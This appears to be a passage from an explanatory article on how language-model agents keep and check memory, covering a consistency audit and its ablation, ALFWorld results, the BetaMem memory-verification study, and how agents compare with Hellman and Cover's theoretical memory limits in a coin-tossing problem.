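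This is the best evidence so far that checking for consistency improves what a software agent does. But the audit checks both for conflicts within the record and for claims that the evidence doesn't support, and the experiment removed both checks at once, so the benefit might come mainly from the second.

The audit also falls well short of a full consistency check. It concentrates on new or changed entries and relies on a language model to notice conflicts. If a record contained the chain of implications from A to Z and the agent added not-Z, the audit could easily find nothing wrong with the new entry. That may not matter in a household task, where most conflicts involve two or three facts about the same object.

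PoS as a whole helped stronger language models less. On ALFWorld, it raised the weakest model's success rate by 26 points over the agent that read its full history, and the strongest model's by 4 points, since that model already succeeded 93 per cent of the time. PoS helped more when there was more to read. In a test where the descriptions of the agent's surroundings grew to 256,000 tokens, it stayed 11 to 16 points ahead of the best rival with each of the three models.

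Checking a memory against its source is a narrower task, and a model can learn to do it well. In *BetaMem*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write memories that were in the proper form and that its original observations supported. The share of memories that passed rose from 50.9 to 86.2 per cent, while the text needed for each stored action fell by almost half. But two memories can each have a good source and still conflict, for example if two people told a robot different things about who owns a key.

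### Could an agent be tested against the theoretical limits?

None of these software agents is close to the memory limits that mathematicians have calculated. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a note of 1,000 tokens can hold about 15,600 bits. Hellman and Cover's machine can tell a 60 per cent coin from a 40 per cent coin almost perfectly with less than six bits. When an agent with a long note makes a mistake, it has usually failed to record the right information, find it or draw the right conclusion from it.

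Better scores can't refute the theorems either. No design can beat Hellman and Cover's limit. The results about consistency checking concern only the worst case, so a program that found every conflict in a thousand household tasks might still take extremely long on a different thousand.

An experiment could come much closer to the coin problem by showing a language model one toss at a time and erasing everything between tosses except one word, chosen from a list of five. The model would then have five memory states, and its long-run error could not be below 0.165. If its error were lower, it would have to be getting information some other way, such as from a toss number in the instructions, which would act as a clock outside the five memory states.

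If the agent scored higher, the result would measure how well it used its five states. A plain counter has an error of 0.275, so an agent with an error of 0.2 would have found a better strategy. To reach 0.2 with a saturable counter, it would need some randomness. Liao and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both set their language models to give the most likely output every time. That makes an experiment easier to repeat, but in the coin problem it would remove that randomness.
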